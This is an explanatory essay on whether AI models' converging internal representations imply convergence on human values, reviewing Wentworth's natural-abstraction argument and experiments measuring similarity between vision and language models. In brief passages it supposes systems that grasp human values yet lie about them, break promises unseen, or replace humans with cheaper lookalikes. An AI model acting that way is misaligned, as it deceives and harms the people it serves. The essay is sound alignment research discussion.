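# Does convergence among AI models imply convergence on human values?

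## The argument from shared representations to shared values

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to encode the relations among their inputs more similarly as they become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that image and text networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

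Some people who work on AI safety see this convergence as a reason for hope. If capable systems come to divide up the world much as people do, they may not need to be taught every human concept, and the concepts they learn on their own may include those that human values depend on. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in 2020, before the 2024 paper. His *Alignment By Default* starts from the idea of a natural abstraction, which is a summary of part of the world that many kinds of learner would arrive at because of how the world is structured.

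### Networks, representations and concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a photograph or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the list with simple arithmetic, and the last layer produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random and are set by training. A program runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A large language model gets most of its training by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of which people wrote. Developers then train it further on sample answers and ratings, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

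A network's representations are the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Formally, a representation is a function f: X → ℝⁿ that assigns each input x a vector f(x) of n numbers. The vector itself is also called a representation. How the vectors relate to one another matters more than the individual numbers. For example, a network may assign nearby vectors to two photographs of oaks and a distant vector to a photograph of a lorry. If a second network does the same, the two networks represent these pictures alike, even if their numbers are quite different.

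A concept in a network is something in its representations that picks out things of one kind and that later layers use. Wentworth's example is "tree". In many image networks, researchers can find a single neuron, or a direction in the space of vectors, that responds to trees even though nobody put it there. In symbols, there is a vector v for which the inner product ⟨v, f(x)⟩ is large when x shows a tree and small when it does not. A person and a network share a concept when they sort the same cases in the same way and draw much the same inferences from the sorting, even if their internal mechanisms differ.

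### Values and alignment

Human values are what people want, care about or hold to be good. The phrase can mean what people would say if asked, or what they would endorse after far more reflection than anyone has time for, and writers in this debate have more than once misunderstood each other by confusing the two. A value concept is an internal representation of what is good or of what people want. Motivation is whatever in a system determines which outcomes it acts to bring about. An anthropologist may have a precise concept of another society's code of honour without being motivated to follow it.

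An AI system is aligned with human values when its motivation fits them. In practice, developers mostly aim more narrowly for a system that carries out users' tasks and does not pursue goals that would lead to catastrophe. Human values may also be the wrong target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that, given humanity's moral record, an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. In the argument from convergence, human values are still the target.

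### The four premises

The argument draws on several authors, and its steps are easier to examine apart.

1. Capable models, trained separately, come to represent the world alike.
2. The best explanation of this likeness is the structure of the world, and not that the models had the same data or the same training methods.
3. What humans value, or the things their values are about, belongs to that structure.
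4. A system that has the concept of what humans value will act on it, or people can easily make it do so.

Huh and colleagues defend claims close to the first two premises, but go no further. The implications they list concern training on images and text together, translating between the two, and the hope that larger models will make fewer false statements and amplify bias less. They do not list any implications for human values. They mention an idea with moral content only as a difficulty, because no picture readily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech."

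Premise 2 extends the argument to people. Premise 1 compares only models, and two models might agree while both differ from every human being. If the structure of the world explains their agreement, then people, who have to navigate the same world, should divide it up in many of the same ways, and so should a future system built differently. If shared data explains it, the agreement may last only as long as the models share data.

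Wentworth argues for premise 3 by comparing humans to trees. A tree is a collection of biological accidents, but "tree" is still a good summary of everything about a tree that affects things at a distance. Wentworth takes "human" to be a good summary in the same way, and thinks that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, as part of the information in the summary. This would explain how human values could be a natural category even though they look like a collection of accidents, rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce.

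The phrase "or the things their values are about" allows a weaker version of the argument. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, any specific moral outlook, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction. Parts of human values might be, and so might the things in the world that people care about. For example, health may be a natural abstraction even if the importance parents attach to their child's health is not.

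Premise 3 also has a modest and an ambitious reading. The modest reading is that human values are a fact about one species, and any system that deals with humans has reason to model those values, just as a system that deals with bees has reason to model their search for nectar. The ambitious reading is that learners would arrive at something like human values even if they had never met a human. The argument requires only the modest reading, though some of its supporters hold the ambitious one.

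The last premise also has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that a system with a good concept of human values will tend to act on it unprompted. The weaker and more common version is that engineers could make the system act on it. *Convergence of abstractions*, a description of a research programme, suggests that once a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, engineers could build a relatively simple optimiser around the model and give it that representation as its target. The same text says this plan is far from sufficient for safe superintelligence.

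Wentworth describes a less direct route. Developers first train a network to predict, and it forms a concept of human values along the way. They then train it on data about what people want. These data are only a proxy for what people really value, since raters make mistakes and approve of things that only look good. The hope is that the system will score well by using the value concept it already has, because that is easier than learning the quirks of the rating process. The data must therefore be accurate enough for human values to be useful in predicting the ratings, but too noisy for the system to model the rating process itself. Wentworth grants that there may be no data that meet both conditions.

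### Three conclusions of rising strength

People who say that AI systems "share our concepts" may be drawing any of three conclusions. The concept of a promise can show how they differ. Suppose Ann tells Ben on Monday that she will drive him to the airport on Friday.

The weakest conclusion is that we can translate the system's concepts into ours. For example, researchers could find a representation of promising that is active when Ann gives Ben her word, but not when she merely predicts that she will be near the airport that day. They could then tell when the system was treating a remark as a promise. This conclusion needs premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3, since a translatable concept can be as neutral as "electron". For today's language models, it might hold even without premise 2, because they learned from human writing and may have picked up human concepts, including moral ones, for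 that reason alone. We can't assume the same of a system that learns in some other way.

A stronger conclusion, which requires premise 3 as well as the first two, is that the system contains a usable value concept. Such a system would represent what a promise is and what is good or bad about keeping or breaking one. It would distinguish Ann staying in bed on Friday from Ann taking her sick child to hospital, and would represent that Ben can release her from her promise.

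To be usable, a value concept must also be simple enough in form for people to find it, or the system must give them its contents on request. Wentworth illustrates this with a thought experiment about a computer simulation of every molecule in Ann and Ben. The simulation would predict whatever they do, so it would contain everything there is to know about their values, but nobody could point to where. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A system that merely understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent, whereas Barnett's value function is one that people can consult about any outcome.

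The strongest conclusion is that the system acts on the concept. If it has promised to do something for Ben on Friday, it does it then, even if it would gain by breaking the promise and nobody would find out. This conclusion requires all four premises. The fourth does not follow from the other three, since a swindler who lives by false promises needs an excellent grasp of what promises are and when people rely on them. The philosophical paper *Mind and value* calls an "ought" shruggable if a person can intelligibly accept it and still reply, "But what's that to me?" Philosophers have long disputed whether moral oughts are shruggable, and the answer bears directly on the version of premise 4 in which the concept moves the system to act unprompted.

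A person can act on a value concept in two ways. Ann may simply want to keep her word. Or she may want to do whatever is best, believe that keeping her word is best, and be willing to act differently if she learns otherwise. *Convergence and compromise*, an essay on how people might come to agree about the good, requires the second attitude for its strongest kind of convergence. Philosophers call this attitude a motivation to promote the good *de dicto*. A system with only the first attitude would keep its promises reliably but might never revise a mistaken view of which promises matter.

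Each conclusion needs everything the weaker ones need and something more, so confidence has to fall from one to the next, and it can fall steeply. In 2020, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values. If that happened, Wentworth saw a 10 to 20% chance that training on human feedback would lead a system to act on that representation. Multiplying these estimates gives 7 to 14%, and Wentworth settled on roughly 10% for the whole path in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

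### Who draws which conclusion

Wentworth's mature position rests mainly on the weakest conclusion. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he considers what would follow if human concepts could not be translated into an AI system's own terms at all, for instance because a faithful translation of "human" would be too long to fit inside the system. Instructions would then lose their meaning in translation. A system that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something that met that description but needed fewer resources. Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be alien in the places that matter.

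Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, once described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale." But in a comment beneath Wentworth's essay, he writes that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts tied to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand," since what is easy depends on who is doing the understanding. He includes human values in this last group, which conflicts with premise 3. He also doubts that current methods can robustly point a system in any direction its builders intend, and guesses that this doubt, which concerns premise 4, accounts for more of the disagreement.

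Barnett defends something close to the second conclusion, but argues from what models do rather than from the structure of the world. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones on request, nearly as well as an average person. Barnett concluded that specifying human values had proved easier than MIRI once suggested, but expressly left open whether GPT-4 cared about them. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements, and that the hard part was shaping what it prefers. Another critic compared consulting GPT-4 to ringing a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good, which nobody would count as progress on alignment. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett leans towards the third conclusion, at least for GPT-4. He considers it possible that the model understands morality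 without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises in the ordinary way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), takes a position between the two camps. Natural selection could not aim human motivation at spreading our genes as such, because until recently no human had that concept. Language models, by contrast, acquire the concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in training, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it more likely, though not certain, that such concepts will shape the models' motivations. But he doesn't think safety depends on this, because a system that reliably refused to seize power would be safe in the way that matters most to him, even if the concepts behind its refusal were strange to us. On his view, then, a failure of the argument from convergence would not by itself make alignment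 hopeless.

The researcher known as davidad makes the boldest claim, saying in a 2026 dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, *Is there a natural abstraction of good*, that recent language models do more than mirror human values and have grasped what it means to be good. Alfour answers that neither people nor models have yet discovered a natural abstraction of good.

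## How similarity between models is measured, and what has been found

The first premise of the argument is that capable models, trained separately, come to represent the world in similar ways. Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same inputs and recording the list of numbers, or vector, that each produces for each input. They compare how each network relates the inputs to one another rather than the numbers themselves, because one network may use 768 numbers for a picture and another 4,096. Papers often call this similarity "alignment", which is unrelated to alignment with human values.

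### Kernels and shared neighbours

A network's kernel is the function K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where f(x) and f(y) are the network's vectors for inputs x and y. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. Researchers usually scale every vector to length 1 first. The kernel is then the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Huh and colleagues consider two networks alike to the extent that their kernels are alike.

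Their main measure is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they list the k inputs closest to it in the first network and the k closest in the second. They count the inputs that appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all inputs.

For example, suppose two networks turn six pictures into vectors of length 1 in a plane, so that one angle describes each vector. Network A puts the cat at 0°, the dog at 10°, the horse at 25°, the van at 90°, the bus at 110° and the tram at 118°. Network B puts the cat at 0°, the dog at 20°, the horse at 38°, the bus at 70°, the van at 78° and the tram at 100°. The kernel for cat and dog is cos 10° ≈ 0.98 in A and cos 20° ≈ 0.94 in B. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows, closest first.

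| Picture | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | cat, horse | horse, cat | 2 |
| horse | dog, cat | dog, bus | 1 |
| van | bus, tram | bus, tram | 2 |
| bus | tram, van | van, tram | 2 |
| tram | bus, van | van, bus | 2 |

Eleven of the twelve places match, so the overlap is 11/12, or about 0.92. Some of that overlap would occur by chance. If someone shuffled the labels on B's pictures, each of the other five pictures would have a 2 in 5 chance of landing on the cat's list in B. An average of 0.8 of the cat's two neighbours in A would then match, and dividing by k = 2 gives a chance overlap of 0.4. In general, the chance level is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs.

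With k = 1, only the cat, the horse and the van have the same closest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap drops to 0.5, against a chance level of 0.2. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but they arrange the items within each group differently. The choice of k therefore determines whether the measure captures coarse or fine similarity.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs instead of only the close ones. It puts each network's kernel values in a table, with a row and a column for every input, and adjusts the table so that each row and column averages zero. This removes any similarity that all the inputs share. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as a single list of numbers, and it equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. It can fall when a network stretches some distances more than others, even if every input keeps the same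 neighbours. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, also uses all pairs. It usually checks whether two networks rank the distances between pairs in the same order.

### The 2024 experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training task and data. They scored each model on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, grouped the models by their results, and measured neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. Overlap was highest among the models that solved the most tasks and low among the weak ones.

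To compare language models with vision models, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model received the picture and the language model received its caption, so the two kernels covered the same items. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched the language models better than other vision models did, but they lost some of this similarity after further training to label pictures.

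The highest score in this comparison was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the best-matched models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. The test used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, which is 0.1 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real difference.

Scores between models of the same kind give a baseline for judging scores between vision and language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of vision models score up to 0.54 on the Wikipedia pictures and that a pair of language models scores about 0.5. A score of 1 is therefore an unrealistic standard, but a recent vision model and a recent language model still scored only 0.14. On two collections with better captions, such pairs scored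 above 0.3, which is higher than the score between CLIP's own picture and text vectors, even though CLIP is trained to bring the two together.

### How size inflates the scores

Larger models might score higher on similarity measures simply because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this happens.

Width, the number of entries in each vector, can inflate CKA scores. When two unrelated sets of random vectors have many entries and there are few inputs, some entries in one set will rise and fall with entries in the other by chance, and CKA adds up these chance matches. Gröger and colleagues show that for random vectors the resulting score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the width divided by the number of inputs. In the Wikipedia comparison, this ratio ranged from about 0.2 to 8. According to EPFL's *Do AI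 systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the project began with the question of why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that had not been trained on any data.

The other is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so deeper networks look more alike. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper.

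Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. They compute the score for the true pairs of pictures and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. They shuffle the captions at random, in the same way for every layer, and repeat the whole computation. Whatever similarity remains is accidental.
3. They do this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
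4. They turn the true score s into (s − t)/(1 − t), or into 0 if s is below the threshold. A perfect score stays at 1.

For example, suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The large model's raw score is a third higher, but its corrected score is slightly lower, at 0.118 compared with 0.125.

Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Neighbour overlap barely changed and kept a correlation of about 0.85, as expected, since its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after correction, which suggests that the models share neighbours but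 not the distances to them. Comparisons between video models and language models gave a similar result.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry would also share local neighbourhoods, but the reverse does not hold. Gröger told EPFL that models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and that this matters for alignment.

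### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two respects, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Neighbour overlap looks only at close items and ignores exact distances, while CKA takes in all items and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two differences by distinguishing relational structure (which items are linked with which) from metric geometry (the actual distances and similarities) and measuring each at a local and a global scale.

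The global measure used for this compares minimum spanning trees, which depend on the order of the distances between items but not on their sizes. A tree is built by going through all pairs of items from the closest to the furthest and linking a pair whenever that joins two parts that are not yet connected. This joins n items with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For the six pictures, A's tree links cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–van, van–bus and bus–tram. B's tree links cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–bus, bus–van and van–tram. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6.

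To restore distance information, You et al. give each shared link less weight the more its length differs between the two networks. The weight is exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths after rescaling and τ sets the tolerance for differences. If one length is twice the other, the weight is one half at τ = 1 and about one thousandth at τ = 0.1.

You and colleagues tested the same 204 pairs of models with the shuffling correction. Neighbour overlap and tree overlap were both above chance for every pair, and both generally rose with model size. The two measures gave almost identical rankings of the pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both scores fell when distances also had to be similar. At a tolerance of τ = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap 35%, and at τ = 0.01 both kept less than 6%. Part of this fall is automatic, because a stricter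 tolerance can only lower the score. The trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence that distances converge less. They conclude that relational structure converges both locally and globally, but metric geometry converges much less.

The global half of this conclusion is open to doubt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-picture example, all three shared links are of this kind, but the long link between the animals and the vehicles differs. On real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links, so most of the evidence from trees repeats the evidence from neighbours. The longer links also matched more often than chance in almost all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this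 agreement improves in larger models.

Shi and colleagues also question the case against global convergence. The threshold in Gröger and colleagues' correction depends on the layers most prone to accidental similarity, which may not be the layers where the true similarity is highest. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four language model families they examined. They regard global convergence as an open question.

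Another of their results makes all these trends look more fragile. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. In one family of language models, skipping this step turned a rising trend at the middle layers into a falling one, for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

Finally, two networks might have the same structure and differ only in how they stretch distances. Shi and colleagues tested this on vision and language models by allowing any stretching that preserves the order of distances. This explained almost none of the difference that remained after a simple change of scale. The models therefore differ in which pairs of things are closer together.

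### Larger and less tidy data

If a collection of 1,024 pictures contains only two cars, both networks will probably list each car as a neighbour of the other, however differently they represent cars. In a collection of millions, a vision model's nearest neighbour for a car may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption that names the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is less than one neighbour in a hundred. For pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections.

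When Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, so that it always covered the closest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in overlap with a fixed k is at least partly a change of scale, since the k nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection. This is true, but the conclusion still holds, because identical representations would match at every scale, and models of the same kind come much closer to this.

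Short captions might lower the measured similarity between vision and language models, because they leave out most of what a picture shows. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of labelled photographs. Similarity rose with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), it levelled off at 51 to 58% of the similarity between vision models. Most of what the vision and language models shared lay in the three strongest directions of variation, and adding the finer ones lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.55. Six language models ordered the pictures within each category almost identically, so the fine detail was not noise.

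Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models are still becoming more like vision models, by repeating the original Wikipedia test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured language ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning, similarity to the vision model rose with ability among the older models but levelled off among the recent ones. When they used two of Huh and colleagues' measures of language ability, the upward trend partly continued.

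Herbst and colleagues suggest that poor captions hide some of the trend. Across 21 language models, they correlated similarity to a vision model with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, 0.26 with short machine-written ones, and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on school mathematics had no significant correlation with similarity to vision, so the trend may be limited to knowledge about things that pictures show. These results are consistent with the levelling off, because a correlation across old and new models together can be positive even if the newest models fall below the trend line for older ones.

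Captions can also lower measured similarity because people describe the same scene differently. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this variation as measurement error. In this model, the observed CKA equals the CKA between the average representations of each scene, multiplied by a reliability between 0 and 1 for the pictures and another for the captions. If the CKA between averages is 0.6, the pictures are fully reliable and a single caption has a reliability of 0.5, the observed CKA is 0.3. With several captions per scene, researchers can estimate the captions' reliability and correct for it.

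The correction changes which language models look most like vision models. In the raw scores, a language model with 22 million adjustable weights scored higher than every model with 7 billion. After correction on a set of video clips, it scored lower than every model in the Pythia family. Within that family, raw scores declined as the models grew, largely because the larger models gave less consistent vectors to different captions of the same scene. After correction, the trend with size depended on which dataset Kutlu used. Raw scores from single captions are therefore poor evidence for or against convergence.

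### Models that predict an environment

Most of these experiments compare how networks represent still pictures and sentences. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, and an AI system can use one to plan. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built world models for five simulated tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model combined an already trained vision network with a predictor that learned to forecast the vision network's next output. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed.

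Li and colleagues chose one successful world model as a reference and tracked during training how many neighbours the other predictors shared with it. Two predictors that worked from quite different vision networks became more similar to the reference in most of the tasks. Overlap was usually lower in the predictors after the first round of training than in the vision networks, and then it often rose, so the predictors had not simply inherited this similarity.

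Li and colleagues also used a test called stitching, in which they joined layers of one predictor to layers of another through a small trained adapter. Several of these hybrids could still plan with limited loss of performance. Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, which neighbour overlap cannot test.

The one model that used a ResNet for vision, an older design than the transformers in the others, remained dissimilar to the rest. It was much worse at most of the tasks, which is consistent with the idea that only competent models are alike, but in one maze it reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than three of the models that resembled the reference most. Two systems can evidently do a task about equally well and still represent it differently.

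### Comparisons with people

Similarity between models would be of little use for recovering human concepts if models resembled only one another. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. It used each model's vectors to predict the activity at each point in the brain, and tested the predictions on new photographs. In some higher visual areas, the typical model reached about 60% of the best score possible given the noise in the scans. Models that were better at recognising objects resembled both the brain and the best-performing model more closely.

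Research on language uses much the same method. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues, for instance, found that prediction quality grows with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size improves prediction by about the same amount.

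Some of the studies in the review point the other way. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Longer vectors give a statistical prediction more variables to fit, whether or not the network has learned anything, much as width inflates CKA. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already predicts brain activity about as well as models trained on billions. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights did as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, while models with 1 billion did clearly worse. On this evidence, similarity to the brain rises at first and then levels off in models far less capable than today's best.

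*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares human and model ratings of meaning along several dimensions. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (how alive something seems). This exception matters for the argument about values because emotion is probably closer to what people value than most of the other dimensions are.

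Models also match people's answers more easily than they match the relations among those answers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) examines judgements of figurative sentences, including sarcasm and recent slang. The models' judgements of individual sentences followed people's fairly well, GPT-4's most closely. When the researchers used RSA to compare the relations among the sentences, the models consistently resembled people less than people resembled each other.

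### The form of premise 1 that the evidence supports

For premise 1, these experiments support at most the claim that capable networks, trained separately, sort familiar things into much the same broad groups, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text. Networks of the same kind also share much of the finer detail. The similarity between vision and language models tends to increase with a model's knowledge of the world, at least when the captions are clean, but it may be levelling off in recent models. There is no good evidence that all capable networks are approaching a single geometry.

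This makes it plausible that researchers could find a new system's counterpart to "dog" or "vehicle". It gives much weaker support for concepts such as "promise", because comparisons between vision and language depend on things that a camera can record. The same photograph could go with Ann's promise to drive Ben to the airport and with her prediction that she will be near the airport that day. Vision and language models have so far agreed least on fine distinctions of this kind.

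## Why models converge: the world, the data or the training

Most AI models learn from text and photographs that people made, and most follow a few popular designs and training methods. The likeness between models may come from this shared data or design instead of from the structure of the world, which is the explanation in premise 2. If so, the likeness may not extend to a future system that differs in both data and design.

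### Three pressures towards one solution

Huh and colleagues name three pressures that should push networks towards the same representation. One is the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to tell day from night can use the average brightness of a picture. If it must also name animals, judge distances and read road signs, far fewer representations will work. Predicting text involves many tasks, because the next word can depend on grammar, arithmetic or what happens to a dropped glass. More data has the same effect, since every example adds a constraint.

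Larger size also pushes models to converge. A network's design limits which functions it can compute. Suppose some training goal has a single best representation. Two small networks may both be unable to reach it, and learn different approximations instead. Two large ones are more likely to be able to reach it, so they can converge on it even if their designs differ.

The third pressure towards convergence is a bias towards simple solutions. Without it, large networks could fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways, and so diverge. Developers encourage simplicity, for example by penalising large weights, but networks seem to favour simple fits even without such penalties. On this hypothesis, the bias grows stronger as networks get bigger.

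All three pressures explain why networks that face the same problem would find the same solution, but that solution reflects the world only if the data do. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* shows that, as the data grow, a learner that follows the rules of probability puts nearly all its confidence in the weights that best approximate the distribution behind the data. Sufficiently flexible models must then learn the same function, but if the data give a slanted picture of the world, they will all learn the slant. The paper also proves that models of unequal ability learn different representations, and that these differ more as the data grow.

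Learning the same function does not guarantee the same internal structure either. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies abstract machines that take in actions, produce observations and keep track of the past in hidden states. If the machines can have any form, two of them can behave identically even though no map between their hidden states preserves the structure, even approximately. But if their states are vectors and their updates are linear, the smallest machines with nearly the same behaviour all map onto a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for machines in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state. Experiments have found traces of this last kind of machine in trained networks, but Cifuentes knows of none that has found the linear kind.

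### What an ideal learner would recover

Huh and colleagues also derive what one kind of learner would converge on in an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. The learner sees only observations of these events, such as pictures or words. Each event has exactly one picture and one word, so the observations lose no information. The learner is contrastive, meaning it has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and treats a large inner product between two vectors as a sign that their observations occurred close together.

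With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough for vectors to fit it, Huh and colleagues show that the best such learner satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are the frequencies of each on its own, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

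For example, suppose the only events are rain, umbrellas, sunshine and sunglasses, each making up a quarter of all observations. Rain and umbrellas form one group, and sunshine and sunglasses form the other. For two nearby observations, each ordered pair from the same group, such as rain then umbrella or rain then rain, has probability 0.10. Each ordered pair from different groups, such as rain then sunglasses, has probability 0.025. If the observations were independent, every pair would have probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The mutual information of rain and umbrellas is therefore log(0.10/0.0625) ≈ 0.47, and that of rain and sunglasses is log(0.025/0.0625) ≈ −0.92. With c ≈ 0.22, a single number per event satisfies the formula if rain and umbrellas are each assigned 0.83 and sunshine and sunglasses are each assigned −0.83.

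A learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only words would face the same probabilities, because each picture and each word stands for one event. Both would learn the same kernel, even if neither ever saw a picture paired with its word. In this idealised world, premise 2 is true.

The result depends on observations losing no information. Suppose the language has a single word, "accessory", for umbrellas and sunglasses. "Rain" and "accessory" then occur together with probability 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125, exactly as expected by chance (0.25 × 0.5), so their mutual information is zero. A model trained on the words would treat rain and accessories as unrelated, while a model trained on pictures would still place rain next to umbrellas. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof strictly covers only the lossless case. They suggest that otherwise the agreement between two models is limited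 by how much information their inputs share and how much each model can hold.

The formula also departs from the world because its probabilities are frequencies in the learner's data. People photograph weddings far more often than washing-up, so a learner trained on their photographs picks up which things appear together in the pictures.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They computed how often colours occur together in photographs, and compared the resulting layout with one that language models had learned from text. The two layouts were similar, as the theory predicts, and both roughly matched how humans perceive colours. But colour is a poor case for separating the influence of the world from that of the human point of view, because camera makers choose colour channels to suit human eyes.

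### Human experience as the common source

Some philosophers accept that models converge but reject this explanation. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that representations of text, pictures, sound and brain activity share much of their structure. In one experiment they cite, Schnaus and colleagues matched classes of pictures to their names with no labelled pairs, using only how the pictures relate to each other in a vision model and how the names relate to each other in a language model. The best runs matched all ten classes correctly. A classifier built on the same idea labelled 51% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

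Ramidi and Scharp deny that this shared structure shows what reality is fundamentally like. "Dragon" occupies nearly the same place among English words as "dragão" does among Portuguese ones, close to serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents too, yet there are no dragons to explain this. Words such as "hot" and "cold" describe the perceiver as much as the thing perceived, since the same lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one. Words such as "if" and "the" don't seem to describe anything in the world, and many philosophers hold the same about "good" and "ought".

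These examples refute a stronger claim than premise 2 makes. Trees are not fundamental either, but models could still share a concept of trees because of the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. That structure can include human storytelling, as the dragon example shows. If "good" is like "dragon" in this respect, a shared representation of it would be evidence about people. This would fit the modest reading of premise 3, in which human values are facts about one species, but it would give no reason to expect a system that had never learned from people to have the same representation.

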